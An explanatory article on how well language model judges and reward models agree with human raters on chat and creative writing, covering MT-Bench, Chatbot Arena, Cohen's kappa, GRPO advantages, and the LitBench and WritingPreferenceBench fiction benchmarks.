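# How often language model judges agree with people about chat and creative writing, and whether that is enough for reinforcement learning

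## What a language model judge does and how its agreement with people is counted

A language model judge is a language model prompted to grade one text or to choose the better of two. Developers use these judges to rank systems, for instance to find out whether a new chatbot answers better than the old one. They also use them as graders in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes something, the judge scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make similar text more likely if the score is high.

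Some tasks need no judge. For a maths problem, a few lines of code can compare the policy's answer with the correct one. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, describe a spectrum with mathematics and programming at the verifiable end and creative writing and long conversations at the other. A story has no single correct answer. Two good openings to the same story may not share a single phrase, so older automatic metrics that count overlap with a reference text are unsuitable. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, faced the same problem with chat replies. They called the practice of asking a language model to judge the replies "LLM-as-a-judge", which is now its usual name.

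People can judge such texts, and their verdicts remain the standard for checking every other grader, but human judging is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters, mostly graduate students, $20 for judging 20 questions. Training needs millions of verdicts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which taught a model mathematics by reinforcement learning, used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass over the questions produces more than nine million answers to score, far too many to pay people to judge. A model is faster and cheaper and, as *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) points out, does not get tired.

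### The forms a judge takes

In an invented example, a prompt asks for the opening of a story about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work, and the policy returns two versions.

> A. The storm howled like a wounded beast as old Thomas climbed the spiral stairs one last time, his heart heavy with forty years of memories.

> B. On the last night the relief keeper telephoned to ask where the good kettle was.

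Maria picks B because the kettle made her laugh and the howling storm in A felt familiar. Daniel picks A because he wanted a lighthouse in bad weather, and B has a phone call instead. A language model also picks A, giving vivid imagery and emotional depth as its reasons. The model agrees with one of the two readers, who disagree with each other, and there is no answer key to check their choices against.

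In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and decides which is better. Zheng and colleagues instructed the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a short explanation, and then answer A, B or tie. A zero-shot judge is a general-purpose model that works from instructions like these, with no examples and no further training. Models often favour whichever response comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. They counted a win only if the model preferred the same response both times, and recorded a tie otherwise.

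Alternatively, the judge can give a single response a score, say from 1 to 10. This requires far fewer judgments when there are many candidates, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. But according to Zheng and colleagues, single scores may miss small differences between two responses, and they are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

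A reward model does the same work after special training. Developers collect pairs in which people have marked the better response, and train a model to reproduce those choices. The scalar kind outputs one number per response. It usually gives no explanation, and its criteria are whatever the training data put there, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes in its survey of the types. The common recipe, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

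chance that a person prefers the first = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

If two responses have the same score, each has an even chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded human choices as well as possible.

A generative reward model writes out its verdict, often with reasons. The one Jia and colleagues built for creative writing reads two responses, writes principles suited to the prompt and pair, uses them to criticise both responses, and scores each from 0 to 10. Its own training included reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 pairs of writing samples with known human preferences. The reward was 1 when its critique scored the preferred text higher and −1 when it scored that text lower.

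### Agreement, ties and chance

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two judges, each a person or a model, give the same verdict. The usual yardstick is human-human agreement, the rate for two different people judging the same pair, on the reasoning that a model can hardly be expected to agree with people more often than they agree with one another.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose a third reader, Ines, looks at the lighthouse openings and sides with Daniel, so the human votes are now A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of readers agrees, so human-human agreement is one third. The model voted A and matches two of the three readers. Its agreement is higher because it voted with the majority, not because it has better taste than the people. Zheng and colleagues work through the same pattern of votes in an appendix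 and warn that human-human agreement can be lower than model-human agreement for this reason. They add that no judge can agree with individual readers more often than the majority verdict does.

Including or excluding ties changes the agreement rate a good deal. With three possible verdicts, two judges who pick at random agree a third of the time. If the researcher drops every comparison that either judge called a tie, chance agreement rises to 50%. In 2023, the same GPT-4 judge on the same chat data agreed with people 66% of the time with ties and 85% without them. Excluding ties is reasonable for testing whether the judge gets clear cases right, but it tends to remove the close calls. It also removes pairs where the judge's verdict flipped when the responses were swapped, if those count as ties. A policy in training produces many close calls, since all its attempts at a prompt come from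 the same model.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge uses each verdict. Say a reader and a model judge 100 pairs of story openings, with no ties allowed:

| | Model picks first | Model picks second |
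|---|---|---|
| **Reader picks first** | 45 | 5 |
| **Reader picks second** | 15 | 35 |

The reader and the model agree on 45 + 35 = 80 pairs, an agreement rate of 0.80. The reader picked the first opening 50% of the time and the model picked it 60% of the time. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have picked the first in 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of cases and the second in 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, lists a real dataset with nearly the same figures, a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59.

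Whether 0.60 is good is a matter of convention. Landis and Koch's widely used 1977 scale puts it at the top of "moderate". In a 2012 tutorial for laboratory researchers, McHugh considers that scale too generous and calls anything under 0.60 inadequate.

Kappa adds little for pairwise comparisons without ties. Shuffling the order keeps the two verdicts about equally common, and kappa is then twice the agreement rate minus one. It matters far more when one verdict dominates. McHugh cites a comparison of people and a machine looking for abnormal samples, where raw agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.555. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 87%. Nearly every sample was normal, so two raters could agree most of the time by calling samples normal without examining them. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller gap when models marked trivia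 answers right or wrong. One small model agreed with people well over 80% of the time but reached only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a measure closely related to kappa.

Kappa can understate real agreement because it treats raters as if they guessed independently at their usual rates, which careful raters do not do. McHugh advises reporting both kappa and percent agreement.

Reporting both raw agreement and kappa helps only if they cover the same comparisons. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and warn that "85% agreement" on a standard chat benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Their 85% most likely leaves out ties, while their kappa includes them. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but at that rate 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 implies agreement of about 65%, close to what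 the GPT-4 judge scored in 2023 with ties included. The judges may well be mediocre when answers are close in quality, but the correction for chance explains only a small part of the gap.

None of these measures has a pass mark. Calderon and colleagues found no established criterion for deciding when a model may replace human raters, and proposed one. Their test uses at least three people and 50 to 100 examples, and checks whether the model's labels match the group's at least as well as a randomly chosen member's do. This is a sensible test for labelling a dataset, but training uses the model's verdicts differently.

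### From verdict to reward

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method still in common use. *PrAg-PO* (2026), for example, starts from GRPO's formula.

The policy receives a prompt and writes several responses. Each response is a rollout, and all the rollouts for one prompt form a group. A grader scores every rollout. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The outcome is the rollout's advantage:

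advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It keeps the change small by capping how much any one update can gain from shifting the probabilities and by penalizing the policy for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

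Suppose the policy writes four lighthouse openings and the judge scores them 7, 6, 5 and 2. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are roughly +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. Training makes the first two openings more likely and the last less likely, while the third has no direct effect. Every word in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if the first opening scored highest because of its last sentence, training also reinforces the clumsy sentence before it.

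This calculation removes some of a judge's errors. If a judge scores every response two points too high, the advantages stay the same because the mean also rises by two points. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the scores are close together. If the judge scores four openings 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73, more than the clear winner got in the earlier group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, describes this effect for questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. When the judge scores prose, a difference of a tenth of a point may be only noise, but it can affect the policy as strongly as a real difference in quality.

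Pairwise verdicts have to be converted into numbers, because GRPO needs one for each rollout. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the rollout's average win rate against the rest of its group. A group of 64 contains 2,016 pairs, compared with 64 single scores, and training with the pairwise judge in that experiment took about six times as long. Jia and colleagues use their own variant with fewer comparisons, which picks one rollout at random and compares the rest of the group with it. Each rollout gets 1 if it beats the one picked and −1 otherwise, and they use those numbers directly as the advantages.

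A policy can still learn from a judge that is wrong fairly often, because it learns from many verdicts and random errors largely cancel out, though they slow learning. Consistent errors shape what the policy writes. For example, if a judge always prefers a passage about a howling storm to one about a kettle, the policy will learn to write about storms. An agreement rate of 80% is compatible with either kind of error, so anyone considering using such a judge to train a writing model needs to know how often it is wrong about prose and in what way.

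## Measuring agreement on chat: MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence for language model judges comes from a 2023 study of chat, in which Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 6,000 human votes. They concluded that strong judges agree with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other. That figure is right for clear verdicts on the models of 2023, most of which were far apart in quality. Agreement was closer to 70% on the most closely matched pairs of models, and a 2025 comparison on newer models found about 70% agreement overall.

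### The 2023 votes

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and humanities. Every question has a follow-up. In one writing question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and three much smaller ones, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. LLaMA-13B had not been trained as a chat assistant.

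Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who each judged answers to at least 20 questions without knowing which models had written the answers. Their instructions were nearly the same as the language model judge's prompt, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly. They could also see a reference solution for some maths and reasoning questions. Together they cast about 3,000 votes.

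Chatbot Arena is a public website. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and clicks one of four buttons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the buttons as "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. For the 2023 comparison, the researchers sampled about 3,000 votes on single-turn conversations from a pool of 30,000. The votes came from 2,114 internet addresses, and nobody paid the voters.

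| Who is compared | With ties (chance 33%) | Without ties (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench, first turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench, first turn | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench, second turn | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench, second turn | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and a voter, Arena | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and a voter, Arena | 54% | 83% |
| Claude-v1 and a voter, Arena | 53% | 84% |

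GPT-4 agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with each other in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons, and one percentage point less often in the fourth. When it scored each answer separately, its scores agreed with people's preferences on the first turn 85% of the time excluding ties, but only 60% including them, because it often gave both answers the same score.

The paper reports no human-human agreement for Arena to compare the judges with. Each conversation has a single voter, the visitor who wrote the prompt. Comparing Arena's 87% with the 81% from MT-Bench would mix different raters, prompts and models.

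### What dropping the ties does

The gap between 66% and 85% comes entirely from ties, as the published counts show. The first turn of MT-Bench had 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4's verdict and a person's. In 859 of them, neither called a tie, and the two agreed on 85% of these, or about 730. Across all 1,343, they agreed on 66%, or about 886. The other 156 agreements must be comparisons that both called a tie.

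| Outcome | Comparisons (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Both chose the same winner | 730 |
| They chose opposite winners | 129 |
| Both called a tie | 156 |
| One called a tie, the other chose a winner | 328 |

GPT-4 and the labellers disagreed 457 times, but the 85% figure counts only 129 of those disagreements. Some of the other 328 are mild, where a person slightly preferred one answer and GPT-4 called a tie. Others are more serious, because GPT-4's ties include cases where its verdict flipped when the order of the answers was swapped.

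Excluding ties also makes the weaker judges look nearly as good as GPT-4. On Arena, Claude-v1's agreement with people was 11 points lower than GPT-4's with ties included, but only three points lower without them. Excluding ties left 1,944 comparisons for GPT-4 and 1,475 for Claude-v1, out of nearly the same total. Zheng and colleagues note that the other judges perform well when they give a firm answer, but that GPT-4 gives one much more often.

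### Why GPT-4 could agree with people more than they agree with each other

As with the lighthouse openings, a judge can do this by siding with the majority, and a simple model gives a sense of how large the effect can be. Assume that every comparison has a consensus answer, the one most people would choose if enough of them voted, and that each person picks it with probability q, independently of everyone else. Two people agree if both pick it or both miss it:

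human-human agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this equal to 0.81 gives a q of about 0.89. If the judge picks the consensus answer with probability a, also independently, then

judge-human agreement = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

and 0.85 on the left gives an a of about 0.94. By this estimate GPT-4 found the consensus answer more reliably than a typical labeller did. A perfect judge would have reached only 89% agreement with individual labellers, because they miss the consensus themselves in the other 11% of cases.

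The estimate no longer holds if people and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 15 of every 100 comparisons everyone, including GPT-4, picks the worse answer because it is longer and sounds more confident, so they agree on all 15. For people to agree with each other 81% of the time overall, and with GPT-4 85% of the time, people must be right on about 87% of the other 85 comparisons and GPT-4 on about 94%. GPT-4 then picks the better answer on only 79 of the 100. The same two agreement rates therefore fit a judge that is right 94% of the time and one that is right 79% of the time, and we can't tell from the votes alone which one GPT-4 is.

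Comparisons also differ in difficulty, which the model doesn't account for. If everyone agreed on 62% of them and people split evenly on the other 38%, human-human agreement would again be 81%. But no judge could be expected to agree with people more often than that, because the hard comparisons would have no majority answer. GPT-4's 85% is only weak evidence that the truth lies between this case and the model's, because with 479 human-human comparisons and 859 between GPT-4 and people, the four-point gap is slightly under two standard errors.

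If human errors are independent, they should partly cancel out in a majority vote, and GPT-4 should agree with the majority more often than with individuals. It agreed with the majority 85% of the time, no more often than with individuals. This is only weak evidence against independence, because there were about 1.6 human votes per comparison, so the "majority" was often one person.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), a later paper by the site's developers, gives a better clue and includes the human comparison missing from the 2023 data. The developers took 160 Arena battles for each of two pairs of models and asked two Berkeley graduate students to judge them again. These experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

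| Who is compared | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Arena user and each expert | 72.8%, 77.8% | 73.8%, 83.1% |
| GPT-4 and Arena user | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4 and each expert | 81.0%, 78.5% | 76.3%, 79.3% |

Here GPT-4's agreement rate no longer exceeds the human rate. It is about ten points lower in comparisons involving Llama-2-13B and roughly equal in those involving GPT-3.5-Turbo. The authors attribute the gap between users and experts mostly to users' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors.

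GPT-4 may have overlooked some of the same errors as the users. The experts, who had looked things up, picked GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B in 87% and 89% of battles, while the users picked it in 81% and the GPT-4 judge in 79%. Overlooking the same errors would explain the lower figures for the users and the judge, but 160 battles is a small sample, and the judge may have favored Llama's answers for other reasons.

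### Close pairs and order swaps

Agreement in 2023 depended heavily on how closely matched the two models were. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time on the MT-Bench model pairs with the most similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs.

Most pairs of MT-Bench models were unequal in strength, so an average over them includes many easy decisions. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), published by LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, rates all six models on the Elo scale borrowed from chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. GPT-4 had 1,227 points and LLaMA-13B had 826. Of the 15 possible pairs, seven were at least 200 points apart and only four were within 100.

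The hardest test in the 2023 paper used two answers from the same model. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first on three quarters of these pairs, although it agreed with Arena voters 84% of the time when ties were excluded.

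The authors call the test challenging, since even people sometimes cannot tell the answers apart. It is also the closest thing in the paper to judging a group of rollouts in reinforcement learning. GPT-4's results varied widely by category:

| Category | Same verdict in both orders | Chose whichever answer came first |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 86% | 4% |
| Coding | 86% | 14% |
| Extraction | 78% | 12% |
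| Reasoning | 76% | 20% |
| Roleplay | 68% | 30% |
| Science | 44% | 54% |
| Writing | 42% | 46% |
| Humanities | 36% | 60% |

A judge that always picked the winner by coin toss would be consistent half the time. On writing, GPT-4 was consistent less than half the time because it so strongly favoured the first answer. A consistent judge can still be wrong, and the paper notes that judges are confident about maths and code even when they are mistaken.

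The order mattered less when the answers differed more in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 67.5% of the time when it compared GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, and 98.8% of the time when it compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B. Adding three worked examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency on the similar answers from 65% to 77.5%, while asking for two scores instead of a preference lowered it to 51%. The examples left GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench about the same.

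### An agreement rate for writing

Zheng and colleagues mention a breakdown of agreement by model pair and category, but they published rates only by model pair. A rate for MT-Bench's writing category would be useful to anyone planning to train a model to write. For that category, they give the order-swap result and the models' win rates, which range from 61% for GPT-4 to 15% for LLaMA-13B.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) ran newer judges on MT-Bench and found that agreement tended to be higher on writing and extraction than on maths and reasoning. This need not conflict with the poor order-swap result, because the human votes mostly compare different models, and in 2023 a reader could often tell at a glance which of two blog posts came from the better model.

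*Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024) used a German version of MT-Bench to compare two much more similar models, one trained on German instructions and the other on instructions in five languages. On writing, GPT-4 agreed with people only 16% to 18% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 29% to 46% of the time. These rates presumably count ties as a third verdict, but 16% is still far below the one third expected if verdicts were chosen at random. GPT-4 and the labellers must have used the verdicts very differently, perhaps with one side calling ties where the other picked winners. MT-Bench has only ten writing questions, so neither result is strong evidence. Benchmarks of professional writing judgments use larger collections of Arena votes on writing prompts for comparison.

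### Other errors in the 2023 tests

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding anything new, and put the rephrased list before the original, so that every point in the list appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9% of the time. This padding is crude, and a judge that passes the test could still favour answers that are wordy in subtler ways.

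Some judges seemed to favour their own answers. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when it was the judge. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some competing models. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" concludes that there was too little data to say whether the self-preference was real. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard to do.

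GPT-4 also made mistakes when grading maths. With the standard prompt, it failed on 14 of 20 cases, including simple problems that it could solve when asked directly. The wrong answers it was grading misled it. In one case it copied an arithmetic error from a response and then judged that response correct. Asking GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to six. Having it write a solution in a separate conversation, then giving it that solution as a reference, cut them to three.

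The human votes also did not seem very firm. When a labeller disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's verdict and reasons. Labellers judged the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and wanted to change their own vote in 34%. Perhaps GPT-4 had noticed something they had missed. But a fluent argument can also persuade people to abandon a sound choice, and the experiment had no control for this, such as showing labellers an equally fluent argument against votes on which GPT-4 had agreed with them. The 34% is therefore evidence that many disagreements were over close calls, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 was right about them.

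### Agreement in 2025 and 2026

Newer judges do only slightly better on the old votes. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared several models with the MT-Bench labellers and found 67% agreement for GPT-4, 67% for DeepSeek-R1, 72% for Qwen 3 and 56% for Llama 3.1. It reports 83% for people, but comparing the models with that figure is probably unfair. GPT-4's 67% is close to its 2023 result with ties included, and on that basis two people agreed only 63% to 67% of the time. The 2023 data give about 83% for people when ties are excluded, or when one person is compared with the majority. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, shows a smaller gap, with 0.48 for people, 0.43 for Qwen 3 and 0.40 for GPT-4.

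Agreement is much lower on newer votes. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) had GPT-4.1 judge battles that Arena users had already voted on. GPT-4.1 chose the same winner as the user 2,298 times and the opposite winner 1,102 times. That is 68% agreement excluding ties, compared with 87% for GPT-4 in 2023.

Part of this drop comes from how the two experiments handle ties. GPT-4.1 saw each pair once, in random order, and called only about 4% of them ties, so nearly all of its close calls stayed in the calculation. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and its inconsistent verdicts counted as ties and were excluded. By the same arithmetic as for MT-Bench, either GPT-4 or the voter, but not both, had a tie in about 850 of the 2023 Arena comparisons. Suppose the tie was GPT-4's in half of those. If GPT-4 had guessed instead and agreed with the voter half the time, its agreement rate would have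 been about 80% rather than 87%. On that rough assumption, the handling of ties explains about seven points of the 19-point drop. The rest would come from harder prompts and from models that are closer in quality.

Human votes on close models are noisy too, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. *VisionArena* (2024), which collected votes on conversations about images, had three doctoral students judge the same 100 battles. Excluding ties, the students agreed with each other 77% of the time and with the site's users 72% of the time. Under the consensus model, this means a student picks the consensus answer 87% of the time and a user 80%. A judge that always picked the consensus answer would therefore agree with users in about 80% of battles. GPT-4.1's 68% is well below that, although a limit calculated from conversations about images may not hold for text.

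In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, the best judging method gave Llama-3.1-70B a human-written answer to consult. With this method, the model's agreement with people was 2.4% higher than people's agreement with each other. Both agreement rates were lower in some open-ended categories, where raters apply different standards.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) went further into matters of taste by asking 288 people to judge arguments. Two people agreed only 56% of the time, barely above chance, yet the model judge matched the majority 72% of the time. The judge also comfortably passed the test that Calderon and colleagues proposed: in 84% of cases, it matched the other raters at least as well as the person left out did. But the 16-point gap overstates the judge's lead over a single person, because the 72% measures agreement with a majority and the 56% measures agreement between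 individuals. Under the consensus model, people who agree with each other 56% of the time each pick the consensus answer about 67% of the time, so the judge's lead is around five points.

Human disagreement does not account for all of the shortfall. Arena, the organisation that now runs the site, trained a scalar reward model on millions of its own votes and reported in 2026 that the model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 used as judges. Training could not have produced this improvement if the votes those judges got wrong were pure noise, so voters have consistent preferences that a general-purpose model does not pick up from instructions. Arena's explanation is that the competing models are now strong and often neither answer is clearly better overall, so zero-shot judges have difficulty choosing between them. Users' expectations also change, so the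 votes used to train the reward model go out of date.

Reward models also make many errors when people want different things. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with questions that language models answered in four different styles. The models then wrote a prompt to suit each answer, such as a request for a precise legal definition or for an explanation aimed at teenagers. Each prompt therefore has a known correct answer, so noisy human votes can't explain the errors. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly in 70% of pairs, and in 68% of pairs on writing. None of them picked the best of all four answers even half the time. Because models wrote both the prompts and the answers, the result measures how well a grader follows a stated preference, which is only part of predicting a reader's vote.

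Judges also disagree with each other more often when the models they compare are similar. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), language model judges agreed with each other 78% of the time on average, and least often when comparing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B, two sizes of the same model.

Agreement at these rates can still produce excellent rankings. Arena uses its reward model to place new systems on the leaderboard before people have voted on them, and the resulting order correlates above 0.98 with the order from live votes. When two systems are more than ten points apart, the reward model picks the better one over 90% of the time. A ten-point lead on an Elo scale means winning about 51.4% of comparisons, a difference that shows up only over a great many of them. We therefore can't tell from the 0.98 correlation how often the reward model is right about a single pair of answers.

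## Testing a judge against ordinary readers and trained annotators of fiction

Language model judges score very differently on two benchmarks that test only writing. On LitBench, whose labels come from votes on Reddit stories, the best zero-shot judge agrees with readers 73% of the time. On WritingPreferenceBench, where trained annotators scored the texts, zero-shot judges average 53.9%. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a best score and the second is an average, but two models tested on both benchmarks also score 13 and 22 points lower on WritingPreferenceBench.

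### How Reddit votes became labels

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in reply to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Each pair consists of two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes is labeled as preferred. The test set has 2,480 pairs made from 3,543 stories, which average 550 words and were posted after the start of 2023. The training set has 43,827 pairs from earlier years.

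One example in the 2026 version of *LitBench* is a prompt for a story of at most 50 words with a twist ending. In the winning story, a woman sings to thunderous applause, then pours out some shampoo and washes her hair. In the losing story, Satan finally defeats God and smears his blood over the white walls of an asylum. After reading 50 pairs, the researchers noted that the winning stories often had a twist or a joke, while many of the losing ones were dry or confusing. Grammar mistakes rarely explained why a story lost.

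Raw vote counts would make poor labels, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, because a story with two or three may have had few readers. The gap in upvotes had to be at least 25% of the winner's count, which removes near-ties. The winner also had to be the later story, because an earlier story has more time to collect votes and may lead for that reason alone.

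The last filter corrected for length. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a judge could have scored 65% by always choosing it. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until the shorter story won about as often as the longer one.

To check the filters, a small reward model was trained on less strictly filtered versions of the training data and tested on the filtered test set. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the timing rule, and at 70% with the timing rule but no length balancing. In the second case, the model learned to prefer the longer story most of the time. The looser training sets had 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, so the extra data did not make up for the worse labels.

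The filters still allow some close pairs, the closest being a winner with 14 upvotes and a loser with 10. If 24 votes were split at random between two equally good stories, the gap would be four or more over half the time. Many losers have close to the minimum of 10 upvotes, but the winners' counts have a long tail, so plenty of pairs are much clearer than this.

### Scores on LitBench

Each zero-shot judge read both stories, wrote an explanation and then gave a verdict. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two accuracies, so a judge that picked a different story when the order was swapped got half credit for that pair. Random guessing would score 50%.

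| Judge | Agreement with upvotes |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Generative reward model trained on LitBench, verdict only | 78% |
| Generative reward model trained on LitBench, reasons first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% |
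| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |

Fein and colleagues found that small open models agreed with people 56–60% of the time, not far above guessing. But models of similar size beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet after training on the Reddit pairs. Arena's reward model for chat had a similar advantage over general-purpose judges.

The zero-shot scores may be slightly too high. The researchers wrote six prompts and kept the one that worked best for each family of models. Three of the six asked the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, so some scores may partly reflect knowledge of Reddit's taste. Some judges may also have seen the stories in training, since the 2023 cut-off rules this out only for models whose training data ends earlier.

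Open models tested in 2026 do no better. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports LitBench scores for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Gemma 3 12B scored 67.0% without further training, close to its original result, and 69.6% after training on human critiques and preference pairs, including some from LitBench's training set. The best ready-made reward model, UltraRM-13B, scored 69.8%.

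Scores on RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, predicted these LitBench scores poorly. UltraRM-13B scored only 57.2% on RM-Bench. UniRRM-14B had the highest RM-Bench score, 82.7%, but scored 63.1% on LitBench. The comparison omits the strongest proprietary models of 2026, which may well do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Whether upvotes measure quality

Upvotes depend on the text, since the trained reward models are given only the text and still predict the winner 78% of the time. For the 2026 version, the researchers also trained a simple model on features that people can interpret, such as introspection and shifts in tone, and it reached 61.2% accuracy. But a story can win votes without being especially good. If a forum's users like jokes and twist endings, a reward model trained on their votes will favour those too. The researchers call upvotes an imperfect proxy, citing evidence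 that people upvote partly for personal and social reasons and noting that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated.

A study with 46 crowd workers in the US and UK tested whether the reward model's preferences match those of other readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the scalar reward model scored them. Between 10 and 13 people then compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt. They chose the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time. (The 2025 preprint gives 57% for the highest-scoring story and 41% for the lowest-scoring one.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed at chance in this study.

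This is a weak result for what should have been an easy comparison. Readers preferred the bottom story to the top one 44% of the time, but GRPO training with groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, would give the top story a large positive advantage and the bottom one a large negative advantage.

The reward model may have scored only 56.4% because the readers disagreed with each other. Under the consensus model used earlier for chat votes, a reward model that always picked the consensus favourite would score that low only if two readers agreed about 51% of the time, barely above chance. If readers agreed more often than that, the reward model must have missed the favourite for some prompts. Either way, its 78% on human-written stories is a poor guide to how well it works as a reward for training a writing model, which developers have since tried.

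### Trained annotators and matched texts

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, October 2025, revised January 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests taste in writing when obvious errors can't give away the better response. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses in eight genres. Two creative writing instructors drafted the tasks, one of which asks for a poem about the broken refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every task, and an automatic filter removed about 15% for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the instructions.

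Eleven annotators trained for eight hours, then scored the responses from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and good enough to publish, a 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 1 meant formulaic. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths did not differ too much. The average English winner scored 2.9 and the average loser 1.6, so the annotators saw a clear difference in most of these pairs.

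Only four of the eleven annotators worked on English, so the 1,200 English labels reflect the taste of four people who had learned the same scoring guide. They are trained readers, but not necessarily professional writers like those whose judgments are collected in the Writing Quality Benchmark.

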